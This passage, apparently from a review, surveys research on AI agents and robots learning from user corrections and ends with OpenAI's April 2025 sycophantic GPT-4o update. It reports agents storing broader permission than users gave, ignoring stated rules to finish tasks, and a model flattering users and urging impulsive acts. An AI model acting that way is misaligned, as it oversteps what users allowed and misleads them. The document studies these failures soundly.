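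In *The Memory Trap*, agents that wrote their own notes usually recorded broader permission than the user had given. A separate step to determine scope probably helps prevent this. But TellOnce also had an easier task, because the researchers wrote the instructions so that the wording determined the right answer. Real remarks are often less clear. "Don't delete those" could refer to three particular files, all logs or everything the agent creates. A reason such as "I need the logs" suggests, but doesn't establish, that the request will end with the current problem.

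### Remembering a correction and following it

An agent can be given the right rule and still not follow it. To measure this, the researchers collected 142 corrections from about two months of one user's work with coding agents. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks on matters such as cleanup, workflow and style. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences being checked. The table shows how often six models followed those preferences on average, depending on what the researchers supplied.

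| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made almost no difference, so the length of the list was not the main problem. In many failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Clearer scope and checks together added 16 percentage points, although the experiment can't separate their effects.

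The comparison with Mem0 is less clear because Mem0 built its memories automatically from records of past corrections, while the researchers wrote the text rules by hand. Some of the gap between 42.5% and 55.0% may therefore come from better rules rather than a better way of storing them.

The main experiments tested the whole process, including learning the rules. A language model played three users, each with a written profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. It corrected the agents during a set of training tasks, then gave no further corrections during the test. One benchmark was ClawArena, in which an agent answers a series of questions while the files it works with change. These are the results there for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

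| Measure | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem, the best competing system | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that broke at least one applicable preference | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| Task score | 77.4% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |

Giving the agent TellOnce's relevant rules as text, without checks, reduced violations to 49.8%. Adding the checks lowered violations by another 15 points, so most of the improvement came from having well-formed rules. The system worked less well with Claude Haiku 4.5, which still violated a preference in 68.8% of its answers.

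These figures have two limitations. First, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. If it misinterprets a preference the same way each time, TellOnce will correct the agent's work to fit that misinterpretation and score better for it. Second, the violation rate counts only applicable preferences that the agent broke. Following a rule where it didn't belong would mainly lower the task score. The stable task scores are reassuring, but they don't directly measure how often a stored rule got in the way.

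### Three other ways to limit a correction

*MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei that sorts corrections by how long they should last. A task-temporary correction applies only to the current task. The system stores a scenario-specific correction with the conditions under which it applies, and a long-term correction can affect any later conversation. For example, "Keep the temporary files this time" would be task-temporary, while "keep them whenever we're debugging" would be scenario-specific.

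MindMemOS does not save a correction that applies only to the current task, but it can use one to repair an earlier mistake. For example, if the agent has wrongly noted that the developer always wants to keep temporary files, and she says she needed them only for last week's fault, the system can delete the note. The only published evidence for this part of the system is one example about a user's social plans, in which feedback corrected one wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that one case does not establish a general improvement.

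Another approach is to control when the agent receives a rule. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into short commands and links each to the point in the earlier work where knowing it would have prevented the mistake. When later work reaches a similar point, the system supplies the command. A cleanup rule might appear shortly before the agent finishes a long task instead of at the start. The system learns only from corrections and failures, and by default it supplies nothing when the agent's behaviour doesn't need to change.

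Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system in 71 scenarios. In one, they corrected an agent's report on one company and then asked about another. The system followed the corrections 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple system that retrieved passages from old conversations and 10% for an agent without memory. The same team built the system, the simpler one and the benchmark, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

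With Decision Context, the agent passed every scenario it had passed without memory, while each of the four simpler versions failed at least one of them. This supports staying silent by default, but the agent scored only 10% without memory, so there were few successes that adding memory could undo. Unnecessary rules would have many more chances to do harm in everyday work, where the agent usually behaves correctly without them.

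Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly, because the agent sometimes decided against following a rule after considering the reason. This is a problem if the user wants strict obedience. But if she wants temporary files deleted because they clutter finished projects, an agent that keeps them during debugging may serve her purpose better than one that deletes them. Rules without reasons will tend to score higher on a benchmark that rewards compliance.

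*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that stores the conditions under which a correction applies instead of a general reason for it. CounterMem learns from automatic tests, not from users. When an agent's action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes and tries each on a copy of the original situation. If a change improves the result, the system can save what went wrong, what worked better, the test results and the conditions for reusing the correction.

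Suppose an agent has to find everyone aged at least 18 in a database, but its query selects ages greater than 18 and omits the 18-year-olds. CounterMem tries "greater than or equal to" and confirms that the result improves. It saves the correction for use only when a request includes the boundary value. If a later request is for people strictly above 18, the agent should keep "greater than".

### Tasks where the old correction is wrong

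Pu and colleagues tested CounterMem on look-alike tasks, which closely resemble an earlier task but where the earlier correction would be wrong. They compared it with ReasoningBank, a system that saves general strategies from past attempts. CounterMem completed 49.8% of the tasks, and ReasoningBank completed 36.4%. CounterMem's memory made the result worse in 11.8% of cases, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank.

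Pu and colleagues then removed the stored conditions from CounterMem's records, and the rate of harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. This result is stronger evidence for storing conditions than the comparison with ReasoningBank, because ReasoningBank differs from CounterMem in many other ways. Corrections stored without their conditions were also more likely to cause harm than ReasoningBank's general strategies.

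In a separate experiment, Pu and colleagues gave the agent valid corrections from situations that did not match its own. Its score fell 1.1 percentage points below that of the same agent without corrections, whereas matching corrections raised it by 18.5 points. A correction that has passed a test can therefore still be useless or harmful when applied to the wrong situation.

CounterMem can confirm a correction because a test shows whether a query returned the right people, but no comparable test can show whether a developer wanted to keep her log files. A system that learns from users has to infer the conditions under which a correction applies from what they say, and it may infer the wrong ones even if it stores them carefully. Storing conditions also only partly solves the problem, since CounterMem still failed half of the look-alike tasks.

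### Removing a stored error

Users sometimes give agents false information. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens when personal assistants save such claims. In one task, a user insists that people should never throw belongings away and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", a method of cataloguing and keeping everything. The agent saves a note that the user prefers this method. In a new conversation, someone asks for a guide to help a client clear a cluttered room, and the agent recommends cataloguing every item, although the request doesn't mention the method.

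The benchmark contains 1,600 tasks. In each, a user makes a claim during a five-message conversation, then asks three related questions in a new conversation where the agent can see only its notes. Mao and colleagues tested 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A judge model scored whether the answers supported the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The average failure rate on these measures was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

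Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of the notes. But even within the same task, the gap between runs where the agent had saved the claim and runs where it hadn't was 28.4 percentage points, so differences between tasks explain little of it. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a fact.

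Mao and colleagues then used one model, MiniMax-M3, to test ways to undo the error. Between the two conversations, the user sent two messages that either took back the claim or asked the agent to correct or delete its note. In another version, the user told the agent to treat all its notes as unverified. The table gives the failure rates for later questions on the same subject as the claim.

| What the user did | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
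|---|---|---|
| Made no correction | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to edit the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking for an edit reduced failures by about six percentage points in both agents, more than twice as much as retracting the claim. The agent can't see the old conversation in a new one, so a retraction helps only if it changes what the agent has stored. A developer who tells her agent, "That's not what I meant," may still need to make sure the agent changes the stored rule.

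These reductions look small partly because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs. Across all subjects, editing lowered Hermes-Agent's failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9%. If the whole effect came from the 22.8% of runs in which the agent had saved the claim, the failure rate in those runs fell by about 24 points.

Even so, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to edit them. The agents may have added a correction beside the claim instead of deleting it. The edits reduced failures to roughly the level of runs without a saved claim, but the old claim could cause trouble again if the agent later shortened its notes and dropped the correction. Mao and colleagues did not test what happens if the user deletes the line from the file herself, which would leave no claim for the agent to read in the next conversation.

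Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced failures most, but it could also make an agent doubt a valid rule about temporary files. Preventing the agent from saving the claim has a similar drawback. A strong instruction against saving lowered Hermes-Agent's overall failure rate to 29.3%, about as much as editing did. Mao and colleagues did not measure how many useful notes either approach would lose.

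Some systems resolve conflicting notes without waiting for the user. Between conversations, *MindMemOS* archives outdated notes and links them to their replacements to keep a record of the change. With GPT-5-mini, this raised accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% on a test in which the newer of two conflicting facts was always right. But a user's newer instruction shouldn't always replace an older one. If the agent had mistakenly stored "keep the temporary files" as a lasting rule, preferring the newer note would archive the developer's original rule and keep the mistake.

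### Real users, longer use and shared projects

TellOnce compared its method for simulating users with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulation recognised 95.3% of the moments when the real person had made a correction and gave no feedback at 94.0% of the others. But its feedback identified the preference behind only 66.8% of all the real corrections. The simulated users are therefore a reasonable guide to when people complain, but a weaker guide to what they want. Unlike real users, they also don't become careless when tired or forget their earlier requests.

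As an agent accumulates rules, it also has more trouble finding the right ones. In a small test with 16 tasks, TellOnce found 93.3% of the applicable rules when it had 47 stored, but only 80.0% when it had 497. The share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Rules also go out of date, and TellOnce keeps each requirement until the user withdraws it, so a developer would have to remember a rule to remove it. TellOnce tested revisions to existing rules on only 16 real corrections, not over months of a user repeatedly changing her mind.

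Several people may also correct the same agent. One analyst might want it to report a company's recurring revenue by quarter, while another wants annual figures. Decision Context stores both rules and who gave them. If either analyst asks for a report, the agent follows that person's rule. If a third colleague asks, it follows the rule that a majority of corrections support, or neither rule if there is no majority.

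This works well for a report that each person reads separately, but less well for shared code, where one developer's preference changes files that everyone uses. Counting corrections could also let one person who corrects the agent often outweigh several colleagues who each corrected it once. And a majority may be the wrong authority, for example if the person responsible for a project's security has forbidden something that most of the team wants to do. The system passed the few scenarios with several users that Vahdat and Vaezipoor included, but these were short and scripted. None of them involved a team that works with one agent for months and disagrees about its rules.

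## Robots that learn from being pushed or taken over

People correct coding agents in words, which often indicate how broadly the correction should apply, but they can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and a woman sitting beside it presses the arm down because she wants the cup lower. Her push has a direction and a strength, but these don't show whether she wants the cup lower at that spot, for the rest of the trip, or every time the robot carries coffee, or even whether she pushed the arm on purpose.

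### Two ways to respond to a push

The most common controller for robots that people touch is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when the woman pushes it, pulls back harder the further she moves it, and returns to the path when she lets go. The controller treats her push as a disturbance, so she has to hold the arm down for the whole trip to keep the cup low. Her override ends even sooner than a pilot's did on the original 737 MAX, where MCAS waited five seconds before acting again.

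Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) assume in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Their controller keeps the spring, so the arm still gives way, but it also treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong. The software adjusts the objective and plans a new path, which the arm follows after the woman lets go.

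Software could also bend the rest of the path in the direction of the push without changing the objective. Losey and colleagues compared this with learning in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to stop carrying coffee over a laptop. The learning robot followed the person's preferred path after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and effort. A new objective can also affect parts of the trip where nobody has pushed the arm. If the woman presses the cup closer to one table, the robot will carry it closer to a second table as well.

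### Corrections for a single piece of work

Returning to the original plan makes sense when each job needs different corrections. In *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (2021), Hagenow, Senft and colleagues designed a system for factory work in which the robot follows a fixed plan and a person adds corrections with a device like a joystick. The robot's position, or the force it applies, is the planned value plus the correction. When the person releases the device, the correction fades to zero, and the robot learns nothing from it.

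Six people tried the system on three aircraft manufacturing tasks, and the researchers planted a fault in each task. Two of three rivets were 3 millimetres out of line, one patch of an engine cover needed harder polishing, and one of ten passes of a roller would have creased a sheet of vinyl. Participants also did each task by hand and by steering the robot throughout while it controlled only the angle of the tool. The table gives the average seconds of human input, with the total time in brackets.

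| Task | By hand | Steering the robot throughout | Correcting the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting rivets | 7.9 (8.5) | 34.9 (64.0) | 9.8 (44.3) |
| Polishing | 7.7 (7.7) | 21.5 (24.1) | 6.3 (12.3) |
| Laying vinyl | 45.9 (47.2) | 46.5 (82.7) | 14.7 (118.6) |

Correcting the robot took far less input than steering it, but working by hand always took the least time. In the vinyl task, this was partly because the researchers had slowed the robot to give people time to notice problems. With only six participants, they reported averages and did not test whether the differences were statistically reliable.

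A robot that learned from a 3-millimetre correction to one rivet could misplace the next if that rivet was out of line in a different direction or already in line. Learning would help if every rivet were off by the same amount, and Hagenow and colleagues suggest that learning could complement their system in future.

### From a push to a new objective

A robot that learns from pushes needs a way to turn a force on its arm into a change in its objective. Losey and colleagues describe the objective with features, numbers between 0 and 1 that each measure one aspect of a path, such as how high the cup travels. Each feature has a weight. They write the objective as a reward to maximise, but the method works the same way with a cost to minimise, which is easier to follow here:

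cost of a path = (weight on height × height) + (weight on laptop × closeness to laptop) + …

The robot chooses the path with the lowest cost. If the weight on height is zero, the robot ignores height, and the woman has to push the cup down.

Her push affects the arm at one moment, but the cost applies to a whole path, so the software estimates the path she wanted by bending the planned one. The path moves furthest at the point where she pushed, less at nearby points, and not at all at its two ends.

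The software then looks for weights that would explain why she preferred the corrected path. It assumes that people tend to push a robot towards paths that cost less under the weights they have in mind. The more a set of weights favours the corrected path over the planned one, the better it explains her push. Taken alone, this would favour enormous weights, so the software also penalises large departures from the current ones. It chooses the new weights *w* that maximise:

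−*w* · (*F*corrected − *F*planned) − ‖*w* − *w*old‖² / 2α

Here *F* is the list of feature values for a path. The first term is the cost that the corrected path saves, and the second is the penalty for changing the weights. The learning rate, α, sets how far a single push can move them. The maximum is where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives the update rule:

*w*new = *w*old − α × (*F*corrected − *F*planned)

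If a feature is lower on the corrected path, its weight rises, and the robot avoids high values of that feature from then on. If the feature is higher, its weight falls.

### A push that changes two things

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the woman's push lowers the height feature from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of −0.4. The weight on height then rises by 0.2. Her hand also drifts sideways, which raises closeness to a laptop from 0.2 to 0.3, a change of +0.1, so the weight on the laptop falls by 0.05. She wanted only to lower the cup, but the robot has also learned to put less weight on avoiding the laptop.

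The effect on the robot's choice depends on the weights it started with. Suppose these were 0 for height and 0.4 for the laptop, and leave out the other features:

| | Weight on height | Weight on laptop | Cost of planned path | Cost of corrected path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| After updating both weights | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| After updating height only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

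With either update, the corrected path scores better than the planned one, so the robot doesn't need to change the laptop weight to learn that the cup should be lower. Changing it could do harm later, because eight pushes with the same sideways slip would reduce the laptop weight from 0.4 to zero.

In Losey and colleagues' remedy, the software assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, so it updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and closeness to the laptop by 0.1, so only the weight on height changes. The woman can still correct the distance to the laptop with another push.

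The researchers simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods performed the same.

The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a person trying to lower the cup moves it down by 0.2 but tilts it by 0.3, the robot learns only about the tilt. Updating both weights would at least have taught it something about height.

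### Tests with people

Losey and colleagues tested these ideas in two studies with a robot arm, and had published parts of the studies in 2017 and 2018. In the first, ten people each worked with two controllers, one that used impedance control and one that learned. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and started each with a different fault. It tilted the cup in one, carried it too high in another and moved it over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to correct the arm with as little contact as possible. Each person tried every task twice with each controller.

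With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the right one. All three differences were statistically reliable. Participants also rated both controllers on a seven-point scale, where higher scores are better:

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needing little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
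| Working together with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Being easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Participants rated the arms slightly differently on how easy they were to anticipate, but the difference was not reliable. Neither was the difference in whether they found the arm's responses surprising. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to put the learning arm into "another mode". An arm on a spring always returns to the same path, whereas a learning arm may change its behaviour in ways the person can't foresee from the push.

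The second study compared updating all the weights with updating one at a time. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high and, in a harder task, also held it at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which update rule the arm was using, but not how to push.

Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks. Participants also noticed that they had to undo fewer mistakes. In the harder task, the final objective was closer to the right one. In the easier task, where only height was wrong, the arm was better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but it ended up with a less accurate height than when it updated all the weights, possibly because some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the arm discarded the information about height.

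The choice of rule did not reliably change how long or how hard people pushed, or how successful they felt. Averaged over both tasks, the paths the arm followed were about equally good. The second study therefore supports one-at-a-time updates mainly as a way to avoid learning the wrong thing, not to save people effort.

Nearly all participants in both studies had technical backgrounds, and the arms used only two or three features, all easy to see. The researchers chose the goal, so the studies do not show how well an arm would learn someone's own preferences. The arm started each task with a wrong objective, and the researchers did not test how long it should keep what it learned. Losey and colleagues point out that what people want can change from task to task and from day to day.

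### Pushes that no feature explains

The update rule assumes that the person's reason for pushing is somewhere on the robot's list of features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an arm whose list includes distance from the table but not the angle of the cup. A person twists the arm to keep the coffee upright. Each twist also happens to move the cup slightly up or down, so the update changes the weight on distance from the table. The arm then moves unsteadily up and down, and the cup still tilts.

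Updating one feature at a time doesn't help when the right feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate whether the robot's features can explain the push at all. Their software works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features, and compares the person's push with it. If someone wants the cup closer to the table, pushing straight down is efficient. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, she probably wanted something else. The software's confidence in its own interpretation is:

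confidence = *k* / (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ sets the strength of the model's assumption that people save effort. Suppose a push of 4 units would have been enough. The difference in the brackets is 25 − 16 = 9 if she used 5 units and 100 − 16 = 84 if she used 10, so the confidence is about nine times lower for the 10-unit push.

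To interpret these values, the researchers recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. From these recordings, the software estimates a probability *p* that the features explain a new push, and it scales the update accordingly:

*w*new = *w*old − α × *p* × (*F*corrected − *F*planned)

If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If *p* is 0.25, the push in the earlier example raises the weight on height by 0.05 instead of 0.2. If *p* is 0, the weights stay the same, but the arm still gives way under the person's hand, so a push that the software can't explain works as a one-off override.

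The method does not teach the robot the missing feature. The person will have to keep holding the cup upright, but she won't also have to undo a false lesson about the table. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in a shared task, the robot could stop and ask what she means. Asking would be more useful than ignoring her if she is likely to push for the same reason again.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, tested the method with people who pushed a real robot arm and found that it reduced unintended learning. In a further test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide an arm through a whole task. The researchers expected the software to assign low confidence to every possible objective when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and high confidence to the right objective when the robot had that feature.

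Low confidence does not reliably reveal every missing feature, however. When a person pushes the cup away from her body, the push may also happen to move it efficiently away from a laptop. The software will then wrongly infer that she is worried about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list of features grows, because something on a longer list can explain almost any single push. Only varied pushes over time would reveal that no one explanation fits them all.

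### Taking over the controls

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These robots have no short list of weights to adjust. To correct one, a person usually takes over by remote control, finishes the difficult part and hands control back. Engineers can then train the model to copy what the person did.

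When a robot learns by copying a person's correction, what it learns is closely tied to the scene where the person gave it. *OopsieRecover* compared copying with another approach in a simulated kitchen, using five to eight corrections for each task. Training on the takeovers raised the success rate by 40% when objects started in the same places, but it didn't help when the objects or the kitchen changed.

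The approach in *OopsieRecover* is closer to learning from pushes. The person takes over and also describes the problem in words. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then writes a small program that defines a penalty, such as one for tilting a mug, and the condition under which it applies, such as while the robot is setting the mug down. The software checks that the penalty was higher just before the takeover than during it. Later, when the condition holds and the penalty is as high as it was before earlier takeovers, the software predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

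In this way, a correction can add a feature the robot didn't have, which Bobu and colleagues' method cannot do. The condition also limits the correction's scope. Like a rule on top of a bank's model, the program should be easy to remove.

On a real arm, the researchers gave three to six corrections for each of three tasks, such as loading a coffee pod. The arm then completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. When only the positions of objects had changed, the method's lead over the uncorrected model was not statistically reliable. The method also can't directly represent some corrections, such as telling the robot that it is gripping too hard, because its cost functions describe where things are.

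*ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, questions whether a robot should copy everything a person does during a takeover. It points out that even skilled operators hesitate, pull back their hands or need time to adjust to the robot's position when they take control, and a robot that copies them will learn the hesitation too. *ROVE* therefore uses reinforcement learning to estimate how promising each situation is, drawing on the robot's own attempts, the takeovers and videos of people. It uses these estimates to improve the robot over several rounds on two real tasks.

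*BEE* (2026) describes a method that separates the consistent parts of people's corrections from the variable ones. People guiding a plug into a socket, for example, may all line it up sideways in the same way but approach from different heights. The software predicts how a person would correct each movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. The robot stays close to the person's correction where people are consistent and looks for a better movement of its own where they vary. The method averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods, and needed the fewest interventions on all three real tasks.

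The timing of a takeover also affects what the robot learns. If a person steps in after a mistake, she first has to undo it, and the robot may learn to make the same recovery movement when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator could see the robot's next movement and take over before it happened. Training then favoured her movement over the one the robot had planned from the same position. In tests on real robots, this led to substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than training on takeovers after a mistake.

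All these methods assume that the person stepped in to improve the robot's behaviour. The robot should learn nothing from some interruptions, such as being stopped to let someone walk past, and handling these requires a different design.

### Removing one person's corrections

A robot in a shared home may learn from several people, and one of them may later move out or ask the operator to delete her data. Removing her influence looks easy with the update rule for pushes, because each weight is its starting value plus a sum of changes. The operator could subtract the changes her pushes caused.

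But other people's pushes may depend on Anna's. Suppose she lowers the cup from 0.9 to 0.5, which raises the weight on height by 0.2, and the robot then carries the cup at 0.5. Ben finds this too low and raises it to 0.7, which lowers the weight by 0.1. If the operator then subtracts Anna's change, the weight ends up 0.1 below its starting value, so the robot favours a higher cup than before. But Ben wanted the cup at 0.7, so without Anna's push he would have lowered it from 0.9, and the weight would have risen by 0.1.

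Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this problem entirely in simulation. Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot that learned from each session. In one task, the robot carried an object through either a low or a high gap in a wall, and the users disagreed about which gap it should use and where it should put the object down. In another, a simulated arm placed an object on a shelf. To find out how the robot would behave without one user's influence, Pathak and Krishna reran the whole history without that user. Nobody can do this with real people, who would have to repeat weeks of corrections.

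The researchers compared two ways for an operator to remove a user's corrections from a robot. Retraining starts from the original robot and trains it once on everyone else's corrections, mixed together. Replaying uses a log to repeat the other users' training sessions in their original order. The researchers measured how far the resulting robot's actions were from those of a robot trained without that user, on a scale where 1 is as close as random variation in training allows.

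When users took over completely, replaying scored 0.91 in the delivery task, so it removed the user's influence as well as could be expected. Retraining scored 1.30. The researchers suspected that the other users' corrections still carried the removed user's influence, so they repeated the test with everyone correcting an untouched copy of the original robot, but retraining again scored 1.30. Retraining did poorly in this task mainly because it lost the original order of training, in which the latest sessions had the most effect. Replaying the sessions in a random order also gave worse results.

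Nudges were harder to remove. When a scripted user nudged the robot, its action moved only part of the way towards the one the user preferred, and the log recorded the blend. At a nudge strength of 30%, the recorded action was 70% the robot's own. Suppose Anna has taught the robot to steer at −1, towards the low gap, and Ben prefers +1, towards the high one. His nudge produces 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, so the log records an action that still steers towards Anna's gap. If the robot had been steering straight ahead at 0, the log would have recorded +0.3 for the same nudge. Deleting Anna's data leaves Ben's −0.4 in the log, and the robot learns from it again.

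With nudges of this strength, replaying scored 1.50 in the delivery task and 1.69 with the arm. The researchers then rebuilt the nudges using each user's true preferences, which a real operator wouldn't know. The robot kept less of the removed user's habits, but its actions were hardly any closer to the target overall. The removed user had also changed where the robot went, so the others had corrected it in situations it would otherwise never have reached. A takeover avoids most of this problem because it records what the person wanted the robot to do, rather than a change to what it was already doing.

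If an operator stops taking corrections from one person but lets others keep training the robot, that person's influence can persist. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a harmful user who took over the controls and preferred a different gap from everyone else. When this user left, the robot chose that gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot that had never been trained by the user. After eight more rounds of training, the difference was still 10 points, or 15% of the original. The old corrections were still in the stored data that the software reused in every update. When the researchers deleted them and changed nothing else, only 1 point of the difference remained, or about 2%.

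The harmful user had also taught the robot to put objects down outside the target area. This habit disappeared within eight rounds, even though the old data remained, because the other users corrected it every time. The choice of gap also faded completely when the remaining users disagreed with each other about it.

The scripted users never changed their minds or made careless corrections, and the neural networks were far smaller than those in current robots. The results are therefore better evidence of how influence can survive than of how much would survive in a real home. Identifying whose influence to remove may also be difficult. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the log without each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, this method ranked their influence no better than counting each user's corrections.

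Pathak and Krishna recommend that operators who want to be able to remove a person's influence later keep a log of who gave each correction, the order of the updates, and the random numbers used in training. But that log contains the person's corrections, and any copy of the robot saved after her first session contains her influence. If she has asked for her data to be deleted, the operator has to delete both once the replay is finished.

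## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user ratings that changed the model for everyone

A user who dislikes one of ChatGPT's answers can ask for another or press a thumbs-down button. Asking for another is a one-off override, since it replaces the answer but doesn't change the model. The thumbs-down doesn't change the answer on the screen, but OpenAI may use it to train the next version of the model. While the robots that learned from being pushed affected only the few people around them, a change to ChatGPT's model affects all its users, who numbered about 500 million each week in April 2025.

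In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its most widely used model, after training it partly on users' ratings. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

A thumbs-down marks an answer as bad without showing what it should have been, so it isn't a correction. The model may also never give that answer again. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to score unrated answers by predicting how people would judge them.

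*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers collected a million answers, raised the share with hearts to 10% to have enough examples, and trained a model to predict which answers would get one. They argue that paid annotators, who follow a company's guidelines, may not want what ordinary users want.

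According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score an answer receives during reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

Asking for a new answer can also have a lasting effect if the company records the request. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chatbot characters, includes such requests among the behaviours that indicate how users experience an answer.

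### Release and rollback

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded and could not show that users' approval was a poor guide.

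Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. The company chose to rely on favourable numbers over a few experts' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

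| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the withdrawal, notes that it fawned even when the conversation didn't call for agreement.

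The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it was quick and reduced much of the harm, but the model's weights stayed the same. Restoring the earlier version replaced the weights, which also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI could go back because it still had the earlier version and the fault had appeared in a single release. If the fault had built up over 20 small updates, OpenAI would have had to work out how far back to go.

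### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knew from its own records that it had added the rating signal, that the tests had looked good and that none of them measured sycophancy. It was less certain about the cause. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post, on 2 May, was more cautious, offering an "early assessment" that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

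Neither post reports a test of the same update without the rating signal, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy can have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it in models before any training on human feedback, and another that failed to reproduce this with OpenAI's models. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, amplified sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that the example answers that models are trained to imitate were about as sycophantic, per example, as the data on people's preferences. So removing user ratings wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy.

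### How small preferences add up

User ratings could make ChatGPT more flattering without any user asking for that. Users rated one answer at a time, and a user might reasonably like a kind reply. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data that found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

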